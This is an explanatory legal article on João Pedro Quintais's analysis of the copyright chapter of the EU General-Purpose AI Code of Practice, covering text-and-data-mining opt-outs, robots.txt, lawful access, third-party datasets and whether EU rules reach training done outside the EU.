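# João Pedro Quintais on the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

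## The AI Act's copyright duty and the Code written to meet it

João Pedro Quintais is an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and a specialist in European copyright law. Since 2023 he has written about what the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, means for companies that copy books, news articles, pictures and music to train AI models. That work also covers the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they meet some of the Act's requirements. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which companies can build into many different products.

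Quintais has assessed the Code in three texts, two of which appeared before the final version came out in July 2025. *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) examines the Act's copyright provisions as a whole and argues that they do too little to secure fair pay for authors and performers. The article, published in *Computer Law & Security Review*, went online in January 2025. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) discusses the Code's third draft in a June 2025 policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2025) assesses the final text in a chapter dated 17 November 2025, written for a legal commentary on the Act. Quintais wrote it with Michael Veale, who works on technology law at University College London. Their abstract reports "significant omissions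 and misstatements" in the Code, some of which may create a compliance risk for a company that relies on it.

The June brief discloses in an opening footnote that the Lisbon Council received support for the project from Meta and Google, both of which develop GPAI models. Quintais also states there that he did the research with academic independence and in line with the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity. The brief's main conclusion, that EU copyright rules do not govern training abroad, would suit any company that trains its models outside the EU. This gives readers some reason to check the argument more closely, which they can do because it rests on published statutes and court rulings.

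### Text and data mining in EU copyright law

Training a GPAI model requires copying. Developers collect text and images from the web, store and clean them, and run them through the model. Many of these steps reproduce protected works, which EU copyright law allows only with the rightsholder's permission or under an exception. The most relevant exceptions, in the 2019 Copyright Directive, cover text and data mining (TDM). Article 2(2) defines TDM broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

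Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, to mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research. They must store the copies securely and may keep them to verify results. Rightsholders cannot object, and a contract that forbids the mining has no effect. In the January article, Quintais describes how a Hamburg court applied the German version of this exception in September 2024. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit that provides datasets for machine learning, for copying one of his photographs. The court accepted LAION as a research organisation and ruled in its favour, even though commercial companies also use some of its datasets.

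Those companies themselves have to rely on Article 4, which lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But under Article 4(3), a rightsholder can opt out by expressly reserving a work, and the exception then no longer covers it. For material that is publicly available online, the reservation has to take an appropriate form, such as "machine-readable means", and lawyers disagree about which signals qualify. A company that wants to train on a reserved work needs another exception or a licence. Both articles cover only the copying, so neither would allow a developer to publish a dataset that contains the mined works.

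All this assumes that training counts as TDM. The EU legislature evidently thought so when it discussed generative models in Recital 105 of the AI Act, but scholars disagree. In the June brief, Quintais cites Giuseppe Abbamonte for the view that all the copying in training is TDM, Eleonora Rosati for the view that some of it is not, and Tim Dornis for the view that generative training falls outside the definition altogether. In the January article, Quintais called it "mostly settled" that the definition covers training, but left open whether it covers every copy that developers make during it.

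### The two duties in Article 53

The AI Act does not change the copyright exceptions. Like a product-safety law, it sets conditions for placing AI on the EU market, and public authorities enforce them. Copyright, by contrast, gives private owners rights that they enforce themselves in national courts. Article 53(1) of the Act links the two bodies of law by placing two copyright-related duties on every provider of a GPAI model.

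Point (c), the copyright policy duty, requires a provider to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of GPAI models. The summary can help rightsholders find out whether a company has used their work, but publishing it does not make the use lawful.

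In the brief, Quintais raises three possibilities for what the copyright policy duty requires of a provider: full compliance, reasonable efforts, or simply having a policy on paper. He concludes only that the wording points to "some level of compliance", and the text of the Act hardly supports a firmer conclusion. He also observes that the duty refers to EU copyright law in general and not just to training, so in theory it could cover the material a model produces. Recital 106, a non-binding passage of the Act, extends the duty to models trained anywhere in the world. Quintais disputes that extension.

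The duties in Article 53 fall on providers of GPAI models. GPT-4 is such a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system that combines models of that kind with a user interface and other components. OpenAI provides both. A company that only builds its own system on someone else's model does not, in principle, fall under Article 53. Neither does an upstream provider, which crawls the web or compiles datasets without providing the model itself. LAION's dataset work is an example. Upstream providers must still follow copyright law, including the conditions of Articles 3 and 4 of the Directive, but they do not need a copyright policy under the AI Act.

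### Drafting the Code

The Act leaves instructions for writing the copyright policy required by Article 53 to codes of practice under Article 56 and, later, to harmonised European standards. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means.

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two legal scholars, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, chaired the working group responsible for the copyright chapter and are named on it. In the brief, Quintais repeatedly draws on Peukert's earlier publications on copyright in the AI Act.

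The experts published three drafts before the final version. In their introduction to the third, reproduced in dig.watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they had focused on streamlining the structure and making the text clearer and simpler. For copyright, that meant gathering the earlier commitments into six measures. These measures also incorporated performance indicators, on matters such as transparency and complaints, that earlier versions had listed separately.

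The Act called for codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the experts missed that date. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties in Article 53 took effect on 2 August, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Under Article 56(9), the Commission could have set common rules itself if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. A footnote in Quintais's brief links this power to the missed May deadline, but the provision sets the deadline at 2 August, which the experts met.

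On 1 August 2025 the Commission formally confirmed the Code as a compliance tool (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider it adequate for demonstrating compliance with the Act.

### The five measures

The final copyright chapter has five measures where the third draft had six. The drafters removed the draft's fourth measure, under which a company would have made efforts to find out how others had crawled the datasets it obtained from them. The other subjects stayed, with changes to the wording. In the final text, Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out these commitments for signatories, the providers that have signed the Code:

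- **Measure 1.1:** Signatories write a copyright policy for all the GPAI models they place on the EU market, keep it up to date in a single document, carry it out and make named parts of their organisation responsible for it.
- **Measure 1.2:** When crawling the web for training data, signatories do not get round paywalls or other effective technical protections, and they exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale.
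- **Measure 1.3:** Signatories use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they should not visit, and they also comply with other machine-readable opt-outs that meet certain conditions of standardisation or wide adoption.
- **Measure 1.4:** Signatories adopt appropriate and proportionate safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.
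- **Measure 1.5:** Signatories designate a contact point for rightsholders and handle complaints that they have broken the chapter's commitments.

When a measure calls for proportionate action, the provider's size matters, with particular regard to small companies and start-ups. Signatories can keep the policy internal, since the chapter only encourages them to publish a summary. However, they commit under Measure 1.3(4) to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the AI Office and the signatories were still discussing this commitment a year later, at a meeting on 17 July 2026. Following all five measures does not prove that a company's copying was lawful, because the drafters expressly left copyright law to the courts.

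### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission at one point listed 28 signatories of the whole Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight organisations, most of them little known, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission does not explain the changes there.

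Several AI developers have not signed the Code's copyright chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code at all, arguing that it restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the copyright policy duty in some other way. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories. All of these companies still owe the same copyright duty as signatories for any GPAI model they place on the EU market, but they cannot rely on the copyright chapter to prove compliance.

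The Commission lacked full enforcement powers for the first year the duty applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate GPAI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. Quintais explains in the brief that a fine requires a negligent or intentional violation, and that the Commission considers a provider's commitments under a code when it sets the amount. Signing could therefore lower the fine for a company that later breaks the rules. The AI Office carries out the enforcement, and its remit expressly includes copyright policies and training summaries, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

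A week before those powers began, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but left Article 53, which contains both copyright-related duties, unchanged. It also amended Article 56. The original paragraph 6, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity within the Union". In June 2025, Quintais had mentioned this power as a way for the Commission to give this soft law validity across the EU. The new paragraph removes the power, but the Commission must still assess codes and publish the result. In Recital 41, the legislature reasons that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly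 necessary. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

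## Which opt-outs a crawler must obey

The AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs but does not list which signals count as opt-outs. Measure 1.3 of the Code fills part of that gap for signatories that crawl the web for training data or have someone else crawl it for them. It commits them firmly to following robots.txt and more conditionally to following other protocols.

### What Measure 1.3 requires

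Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can give instructions to individual crawlers or all of them. Peukert and Castets-Renard specify the version in RFC 9309, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in 2022. Signatories must also follow later versions if the IETF shows that AI providers and rightsholders can implement them.

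The conditional commitment covers other "appropriate" machine-readable protocols. A protocol can qualify in either of two ways:

- An international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it.
- It is state of the art and technically implementable, rightsholders use it widely, and rightsholders, AI providers and other interested parties have generally agreed on it in talks at EU level.

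The second route is meant to work until formal standards exist. A protocol must meet all of the route's conditions, so a good tool that few rightsholders use does not qualify. The need for general agreement also gives AI companies some influence over which signals they must obey.

The drafters originally planned a weaker requirement. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the chair argued that robots.txt was the only international standard available, so the Code could require only best efforts for anything else. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, opposed this, as did rightsholders. COMMUNIA welcomed the stronger final wording but still considers robots.txt unsuitable for reserving rights, especially for music and audiovisual works that reach the public through other companies' platforms, since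 a musician, for example, cannot edit a streaming service's robots.txt.

Measure 1.3(4) of the final Code still requires signatories to publish how they handle opt-outs. They must also give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes, such as a web feed. This contradicts COMMUNIA's further complaint that the final Code dropped all commitments to disclose publicly how companies handle opt-outs.

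Some rightsholders may hesitate to block a crawler because they fear their pages will also drop out of search results. The Code only encourages signatories that run search engines to prevent this.

Measure 1.3(2) leaves rightsholders free to opt out in any other appropriate manner. A signatory can therefore comply with the Code and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid opt-out that the Code does not cover. How much this matters depends on which opt-outs are valid under Article 4(3) of the Directive.

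### Technical signals and website terms

Quintais's January article and June brief discuss which opt-outs a crawler must obey, but both predate the final wording of Measure 1.3. In the abstract of their later chapter, Quintais and Veale warn about omissions and misstatements in the Code generally.

The Act requires providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", a phrase that does not appear in the Directive. In the brief, Quintais infers from this wording that opt-outs may need technical standards. He finds confirmation in Article 53(4) of the Act, which lets providers use harmonised standards to show compliance.

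This reading is plausible, but the phrase could also support the opposite one. It describes the tools a provider uses to find opt-outs, and a language model that can interpret a website's terms is one such tool. On that reading, the Act would require providers to detect more kinds of opt-out, including some that follow no technical standard. Article 53(4) does not settle which reading is right, because it concerns how a provider proves compliance, not how a rightsholder must object.

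Quintais then takes up a distinction between "legally-driven" and "technically-driven" opt-outs from a 2025 study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the agency that registers EU trade marks and designs. Legally-driven opt-outs are declarations by rightsholders, restrictions in licences, and website terms and conditions. Technically-driven opt-outs include robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which lets rightsholders state an opt-out in a file, a web page's code or the data a server sends with the page.

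Quintais finds it "difficult to see how, at this moment," legally-driven opt-outs could satisfy Article 4(3) for works publicly available online. Technically-driven opt-outs fit the provision better, though Quintais doubts that all of them meet its requirements. A tool that only blocks crawlers, such as Cloudflare's, may not count as an opt-out.

The main obstacle to this position is Recital 18 of the Directive, which seems to make website terms sufficient. It says rightsholders should use machine-readable means to reserve rights in publicly available online content, and counts both metadata and a website's terms and conditions among those means. In the January article, Quintais answers that terms count only if they are themselves machine-readable, which should require a suitable format, metadata, clarity and information about the rights concerned.

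The first part of that answer is strong. The recital gives terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, so they must be machine-readable too. If any ordinary sentence counted as machine-readable, the condition would exclude very little. National laws mostly support this reading. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compares five of them and finds that Germany, Poland, Czechia and Hungary require machine-readable opt-outs for online works, while Slovakia does not require any particular form.

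The additional requirements have less support. Only the Polish law in that comparison requires metadata, and the recital does not define "machine-readable". If text counts as machine-readable when software can work out what it means, language models have made most plain English terms machine-readable. Quintais's words "at this moment" leave room for such a change, and the brief lists plain-language terms among the questions that courts still have to answer.

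### One photograph on two websites

The EUIPO study also separates location-based opt-outs, which apply to the place where a work is hosted, from asset-based ones, which apply to the work itself wherever it appears. For example, a photographer publishes a picture on a website whose robots.txt blocks all AI crawlers and whose terms, written in plain English, forbid mining. Someone then copies the picture to a second website with no opt-out. The table shows how each signal affects a signatory's crawler, and adds a label the photographer could have embedded in the image file.

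| Signal | On the first website | On the second website |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The crawler must stay away | No effect, because the crawler reads the second website's own file |
| Terms in plain English | The Code does not require the crawler to obey them, but copying the picture may infringe copyright | The crawler does not encounter them |
| Metadata in the image file | The crawler must obey if the protocol meets the Code's conditions | The same, as long as the copied file still contains the metadata |

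A signatory that collects the second copy has kept its commitment to follow robots.txt. Whether it has also complied with copyright law depends partly on whether an opt-out applies to the work or to each digital copy, a question Quintais raises in January. If it applies to the work, the block on the first website could take the second copy out of the TDM exception as well. The wording of Article 4(3) favours this reading because it refers to reserving the use of "works". But a company would then need to know about opt-outs on websites its crawler had never visited. Whether the second copy is lawfully accessible is a separate issue.

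The photographer might not add the block until a month after the crawler came. In the brief, Quintais asks whether rightsholders can opt out at any stage of a model's development or only before the mining. Measure 1.3 deals only with crawling, so it does not commit a signatory to delete a picture it has already collected.

Quintais asks whether an opt-out should apply to a web page, to individual elements within it or to a training dataset. The choice matters when a website hosts work by many photographers and only one objects to AI training. A robots.txt block on the whole site would also exclude photographers who are happy for companies to train on their work.

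Signals can conflict, for instance if a file's metadata permits training but the website's robots.txt forbids it. The Code sets no order of priority. But signatories commit to following robots.txt, with no exception for more permissive signals, so in this example they would have to obey the block.

Ownership may also be split. The photographer might have sold the French rights to a publisher who wants to license them for training, while keeping the German rights and opting out. Quintais asks how the law should treat divided rights, and which country's law governs an opt-out when data come from several countries. The person who controls robots.txt may also own no rights in the picture, although Article 4(3) refers to a reservation by the rightsholder. Quintais offers no solutions in the brief and expects courts to spend years on most of these questions.

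### What the courts have decided

Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a picture he had put online through an agency whose terms prohibited access with "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court applied the research exception and so did not need to rule on those terms, but it remarked that it would accept an opt-out in natural language. In January, Quintais criticised this remark as contrary to Recital 18.

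The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and disagreed with the lower court's remark. The agency's terms did not mention text and data mining, but the court considered their ban on automated access broad enough to cover LAION's download, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. The opt-out failed because German law requires it to be machine-readable, and the agency's terms were not. LAION could therefore rely on the general exception for text and data mining as well as the one for research, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*.

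That result supports Quintais's position, but Lawenda reports that the court called the matter disputed and described the legal requirement as open to any technology. LAION also downloaded the picture in 2021, when software was much worse at interpreting ordinary prose. A court could rule differently on a 2026 crawl if it thinks machine readability depends on what current software can interpret.

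The Hamburg court allowed a further appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court must refer any open questions about the Directive to the Court of Justice of the EU, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German court was poised to do so, and that the case raised questions about machine-readable opt-outs. The German court's decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

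Another case about AI training, *Like Company v Google*, is already before the EU court but may not provide an answer. In a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026, the court's adviser said the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

In the Netherlands, DPG Media and other claimants sued HowardsHome over a news monitoring service. The brief cites the Amsterdam District Court's judgment of 30 October 2024 as another example of courts examining natural-language opt-outs, but the finding Lawenda reports concerns robots.txt. The court considered a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. By contrast, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

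### The Commission's list of protocols

In December 2025 the European Commission began the process in Measure 1.3 for agreeing on further protocols. It asked which of the opt-out tools in the EUIPO study were technically feasible and how many rightsholders used them. It planned to hold workshops, publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

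The consultation closed in January 2026. Seven protocols were evaluated and there was strong disagreement, according to a summary in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. CEPIC took part in a Commission workshop on 2 June 2026 and, in its feedback, asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which stores rights information inside an image file. News organisations and picture agencies have used this metadata for more than 20 years, and CEPIC objects to treating it as a secondary standard or one for a single sector. As the photograph example shows, such metadata can protect a copy on a website that the photographer does not control.

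Lawenda notes that the Commission had not published a list by October 2026. Until it does, signatories have no official statement of which protocols qualify by general agreement, which leaves only those that a standardisation organisation has adopted. TDMRep may not meet that requirement either, because it comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, and is not on the consortium's path to becoming a formal standard. More than a year after the Code appeared, robots.txt is the only opt-out protocol that the Code names and clearly requires signatories to follow.

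### Who sets the opt-outs

Most rightsholders who want to opt out depend on someone else's website or software. In October 2026 Marcin Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, measured how often site owners make the choice themselves. Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in recent lists from Common Crawl, which collects web pages on a large scale. He checked the 3,445,751 sites that responded for opt-out signals and compared their robots.txt files with the templates of hosting companies and online shop platforms.

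Only 45,837 of the sites opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. Settings that a platform or hosting company switches on by default accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one company, the shop platform Shoptet. Without its template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

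Defaults made a large difference. The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform opted out for its customers unless they changed the setting, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch it on.

Common Crawl's lists omit many of the sites that block its crawler, so Lawenda also drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, which means the list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. To check the method for recognising opt-outs, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the method's results, and its labels matched them on 299. Lawenda did not test whether crawlers obeyed the opt-outs or whether the opt-outs were legally valid.

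In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt, but Measure 1.3 does not clearly cover all of them. Shoptet's template uses Content Signals, robots.txt lines that Cloudflare introduced in 2025 and that can allow search while refusing AI training. RFC 9309, which is three years older, covers which pages crawlers may fetch but not what they may do with the contents. A signatory could argue that it must obey a Content Signal only once that protocol meets the Code's separate conditions. That argument would affect most of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists.

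Opt-outs written in plain language in a site's terms were much rarer. In a separate sample, Lawenda estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites had one. Counting opt-outs found only in terms would have raised the number of German opt-outs by about 5%. The dispute in the LAION case therefore concerns few websites, although one picture agency can host a very large number of works.

Widespread defaults also raise a problem for robots.txt. Article 4(3) requires an express reservation by the rightsholder, but a shop owner may not know that the platform has opted out on the shop's behalf. The Hamburg appeal court was willing to attribute the picture agency's terms to Kneschke because the agency acted as a licensee under a contract. It is still unclear whether the same reasoning extends to a platform's default setting.

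## Lawful access, other people's datasets and training outside the EU

The TDM exceptions require lawful access to a work, even if its rightsholder has not opted out. Measure 1.2 of the Code sets out what signatories must do about this when they crawl the web. The measure does not cover existing datasets crawled by others, and it does not specify whether it applies to crawling outside the EU, where Quintais argues that EU opt-out rules have no force.

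### What counts as lawful access

The articles of the Copyright Directive do not define lawful access, but the recitals give examples, including access through a subscription, under an open-access policy or to material freely available online. A company that subscribes to a newspaper can mine its articles unless the publisher has opted out. If the company gets round the paywall, it cannot rely on the exception, even if the publisher never opted out.

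Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, quotes Quintais as saying that developers must establish lawful access once their mining is sufficiently located in the EU. He considered this particularly relevant to commercial scraping of freely available content. In the June brief, Quintais asks whether a valid opt-out affects lawful access to the same work, but does not answer. The structure of the Directive suggests it should not, because research organisations may mine works despite an opt-out and would lose that freedom if the opt-out also made their access unlawful.

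Under Measure 1.2, signatories commit not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers. They also commit not to crawl websites that, at the time of the crawl, a court or public authority in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) recognises as persistent infringers. The Code provides for a public EU web page with links to the authorities' lists.

These commitments are narrower than the legal condition. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, discussed lawful access in his November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v Google*. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar's view is that developers may not scrape obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which are large online collections of pirated books and papers. A new shadow library can be obviously illegal before any authority has listed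 it, so a signatory could crawl it without breaking Measure 1.2 and still infringe copyright. The measure also covers only crawling, so it does not clearly apply to a company that obtains an archive of pirated books in some other way.

An ordinary website with one unauthorised picture is a harder case. Someone may have copied the photograph to a second website without the photographer's permission, for example. Measure 1.2 would not exclude that website from crawling, because it is not a recognised persistent infringer. It is probably not an obviously illegal source under Szpunar's test either. If the Court adopts that test, a developer could have lawful access to an unlawful copy, and the photographer would have to rely on an opt-out.

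### Datasets that someone else compiled

Many developers supplement their own crawling with datasets from upstream providers such as Common Crawl and LAION. The AI Act does not require these providers to have a copyright policy. In a blog post about the Code's November 2024 first draft, Quintais called this "a major loophole". He found it hard to see how a model provider could make an opt-out effective for material a third party had already lawfully collected.

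A university that compiles a collection of news articles under the research exception can lawfully ignore the publishers' opt-outs. Suppose a company then obtains the collection and trains a commercial model on it in the EU. The company makes new copies, so it needs its own exception, and the one in Article 4 of the Directive doesn't apply where publishers have opted out. But the collection may contain no record of the opt-outs, and the publishers may never learn that the company used it.

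The type of dataset also matters. LAION's best-known datasets contain image links and captions, so a company has to download the images from the original websites. If it uses an automated tool to do this, it is arguably crawling the web and has to follow the Code's rules on barriers and opt-outs. Common Crawl distributes the contents of web pages, so a company can use its archive without visiting the original websites, and the Code's crawling rules mostly don't apply.

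The first draft of the Code would have committed signatories to reasonable copyright checks before they contracted to use someone else's dataset, including checks on whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler used to build a dataset had followed robots.txt. The final text contains neither commitment. It still covers crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, so a signatory can't avoid the rules by hiring a contractor. But a signatory can download an existing dataset without asking how its compiler collected the material.

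The gap comes from the Act, but by dropping this measure the drafters removed the Code's most direct way of narrowing it. The Commission could still argue that a copyright policy which ignores outside datasets is inadequate. A signatory could answer that the Commission assessed the Code as adequate even though it contains no commitment to check such datasets.

### Why Quintais thinks EU opt-outs stop at the border

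A company can also avoid EU opt-outs by training its model in a country that does not recognise them. Recital 106, which extends the copyright policy duty to training anywhere, aims to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU market through lower copyright standards. In the June brief, Quintais argues that the recital cannot have this effect. His argument has four steps:

1. Copyright is territorial. Under Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, which tells EU courts which country's law to apply, a court decides an infringement claim under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection.
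2. The TDM rules concern copying. If a company does all the copying for a model outside the EU, the law of the place where it copies determines whether it needs permission and whether an opt-out counts.
3. Placing the finished model on the EU market is a separate act that involves no further mining. It therefore cannot breach Article 4 of the Directive.
4. Recital 106 does not change this, because recitals explain a law and cannot create duties. The binding text, Article 53(1)(c), requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that law has territorial limits.

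Quintais concludes that a provider can disregard Recital 106 without infringing copyright. At most, the provider would breach the AI Act and risk an administrative fine. He considers even that unreasonable if the provider obeyed the copyright law that applied to its training.

He illustrates the argument with an example from Peukert, the co-chair of the Code's copyright group. A company does all its mining and training in Japan, then offers the model in the EU. A European rightsholder sues because the company ignored opt-outs. It is uncertain whether an EU court could hear the case. In *Hejduk*, the Court of Justice let an Austrian photographer sue a German website operator in Austria because people there could see the pictures, though only for the damage in Austria. But training in Japan does not by itself make the works visible to anyone in Europe. If a European court heard the case, it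 would apply Japanese law to the training, and the company would probably win because Japan's mining exception is broader than the EU's.

The example depends on all the copying taking place in Japan. Quintais warns that companies may find this hard to arrange or prove, and that some copying could be connected closely enough to the EU for EU law to apply. Training abroad can also carry more legal risk. In the United States, for instance, developers rely on fair use, which is open-ended, and courts are still deciding how far it protects them.

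The argument also applies only to training. Quintais told MLex, the legal news service that published Preiss's article, that a provider would still have to comply with EU copyright rules on "the model itself and its subsequent uses". If a model has memorised a song's lyrics, for example, a court might decide that the model contains a copy of them. Installing that model on a server in Frankfurt could then count as copying in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The brief lists the legal status of memorised works as an open question.

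### Three ways to extend EU law, and Quintais's replies

Giuseppe Abbamonte reads Recital 106 as a condition for entering the EU market. Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to anyone who places a GPAI model on that market, including companies based elsewhere. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further and argue that this rule gives the EU copyright directives direct effect against private companies outside the EU. Quintais replies that the recital refers to the copyright policy duty in Article 53(1)(c), not to Article 2. He also argues that the recital adds a rule on training abroad that Article 53 does not contain.

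This reply is a strong defence against a copyright claim, because neither Article 2 nor Recital 106 makes lawful copying in Japan an infringement, but it is weaker under the AI Act. EU product law can set conditions for what happens abroad. For example, importers of medicines must ensure that foreign factories meet standards equivalent to the EU's. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to respect opt-outs "expressed pursuant to" Article 4(3) of the Directive and does not mention where the training takes place. A court could read this as covering every model on the EU market and use Recital 106 to confirm that reading, since recitals are normally used to interpret binding articles. Quintais himself relies on Recital 18 of the Directive when he argues that website terms must be machine-readable.

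Eleonora Rosati argues that because a company cannot build a model without copying works, the copying belongs to a process with an EU connection if the company offers the model in the EU. Quintais answers that copyright law and the AI Act both treat training a model and marketing it as separate activities. He seems right under current law. Rosati's approach would weaken the rule that the place of copying decides which law applies, since companies sell many products in the EU that they made by copying works elsewhere.

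Peukert has described an "intermediate" solution, under which the copyright policy duty would apply if the provider had scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais's response has changed in emphasis. In the 2024 blog post, he thought ordinary copyright principles already led to much the same result, because the provider should respect EU opt-outs if any of the mining, "most notably web scraping", had a clear connection to EU territory. In the June 2025 brief, he still accepted that some connections can make EU law apply but doubted that server location is a workable test.

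His reason is that a website's content may be stored on many servers. If a Spanish newspaper uses a content delivery network, which stores copies of its pages around the world, a crawler in California may collect them from a server in Oregon. In *Wintersteiger*, the Court of Justice refused to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location". That case concerned which court could hear a trade mark dispute, not which country's copyright law applied, so it does not rule out Peukert's test. But it suggests that the Court would want a more predictable one. Quintais's own position has the same difficulty, because its second step requires a court to decide where the copying took place.

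### From Recital 106 to silence in the Code

In 2024 Quintais found that the code's first draft went further than the law requires, which a voluntary code can do. The draft linked the copyright policy duty to a model's whole lifecycle and did not limit its measures to mining in the EU. Signatories would also have excluded pirate sites on watch lists from the countries where the signatories were established, presumably including countries outside the EU. Quintais called this approach "voluntary extraterritoriality" and considered it consistent with EU copyright law. Companies would have agreed to respect opt-outs worldwide in return for an easier way to show compliance.

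By the third draft, the drafters had removed all mention of Recital 106. In the brief, Quintais gives two plausible readings of this omission. The measures on lawful access, opt-outs and outside datasets might commit signatories to reasonable efforts wherever the crawling took place and whoever did it. Or, because the measures did not mention training abroad, they might apply only where EU copyright law applies. He told MLex that it seemed "prudent" for the drafters to take no position, given the legal uncertainty and the difficulties the Code already faced.

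He expected the answer to depend on the final text, but that text neither extends its measures to crawling outside the EU nor excludes it. The wording gives some support to the reading that such crawling is covered, because signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, with no stated geographical limit. However, the chapter is meant to help providers show that they meet the copyright policy duty, so if that duty does not cover training outside the EU, a signatory can argue that its commitments do not either.

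### Like Company v Google

The case in which Szpunar gave his opinion is also relevant to training abroad. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google Ireland, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and repeatedly reproduced them in chatbot answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The company's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The company relies on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications and does not claim copyright in the articles, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

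The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training. In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Szpunar considers those two inadmissible because he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still added that the TDM exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. This supports Quintais's view that the EU definition of TDM covers AI training.

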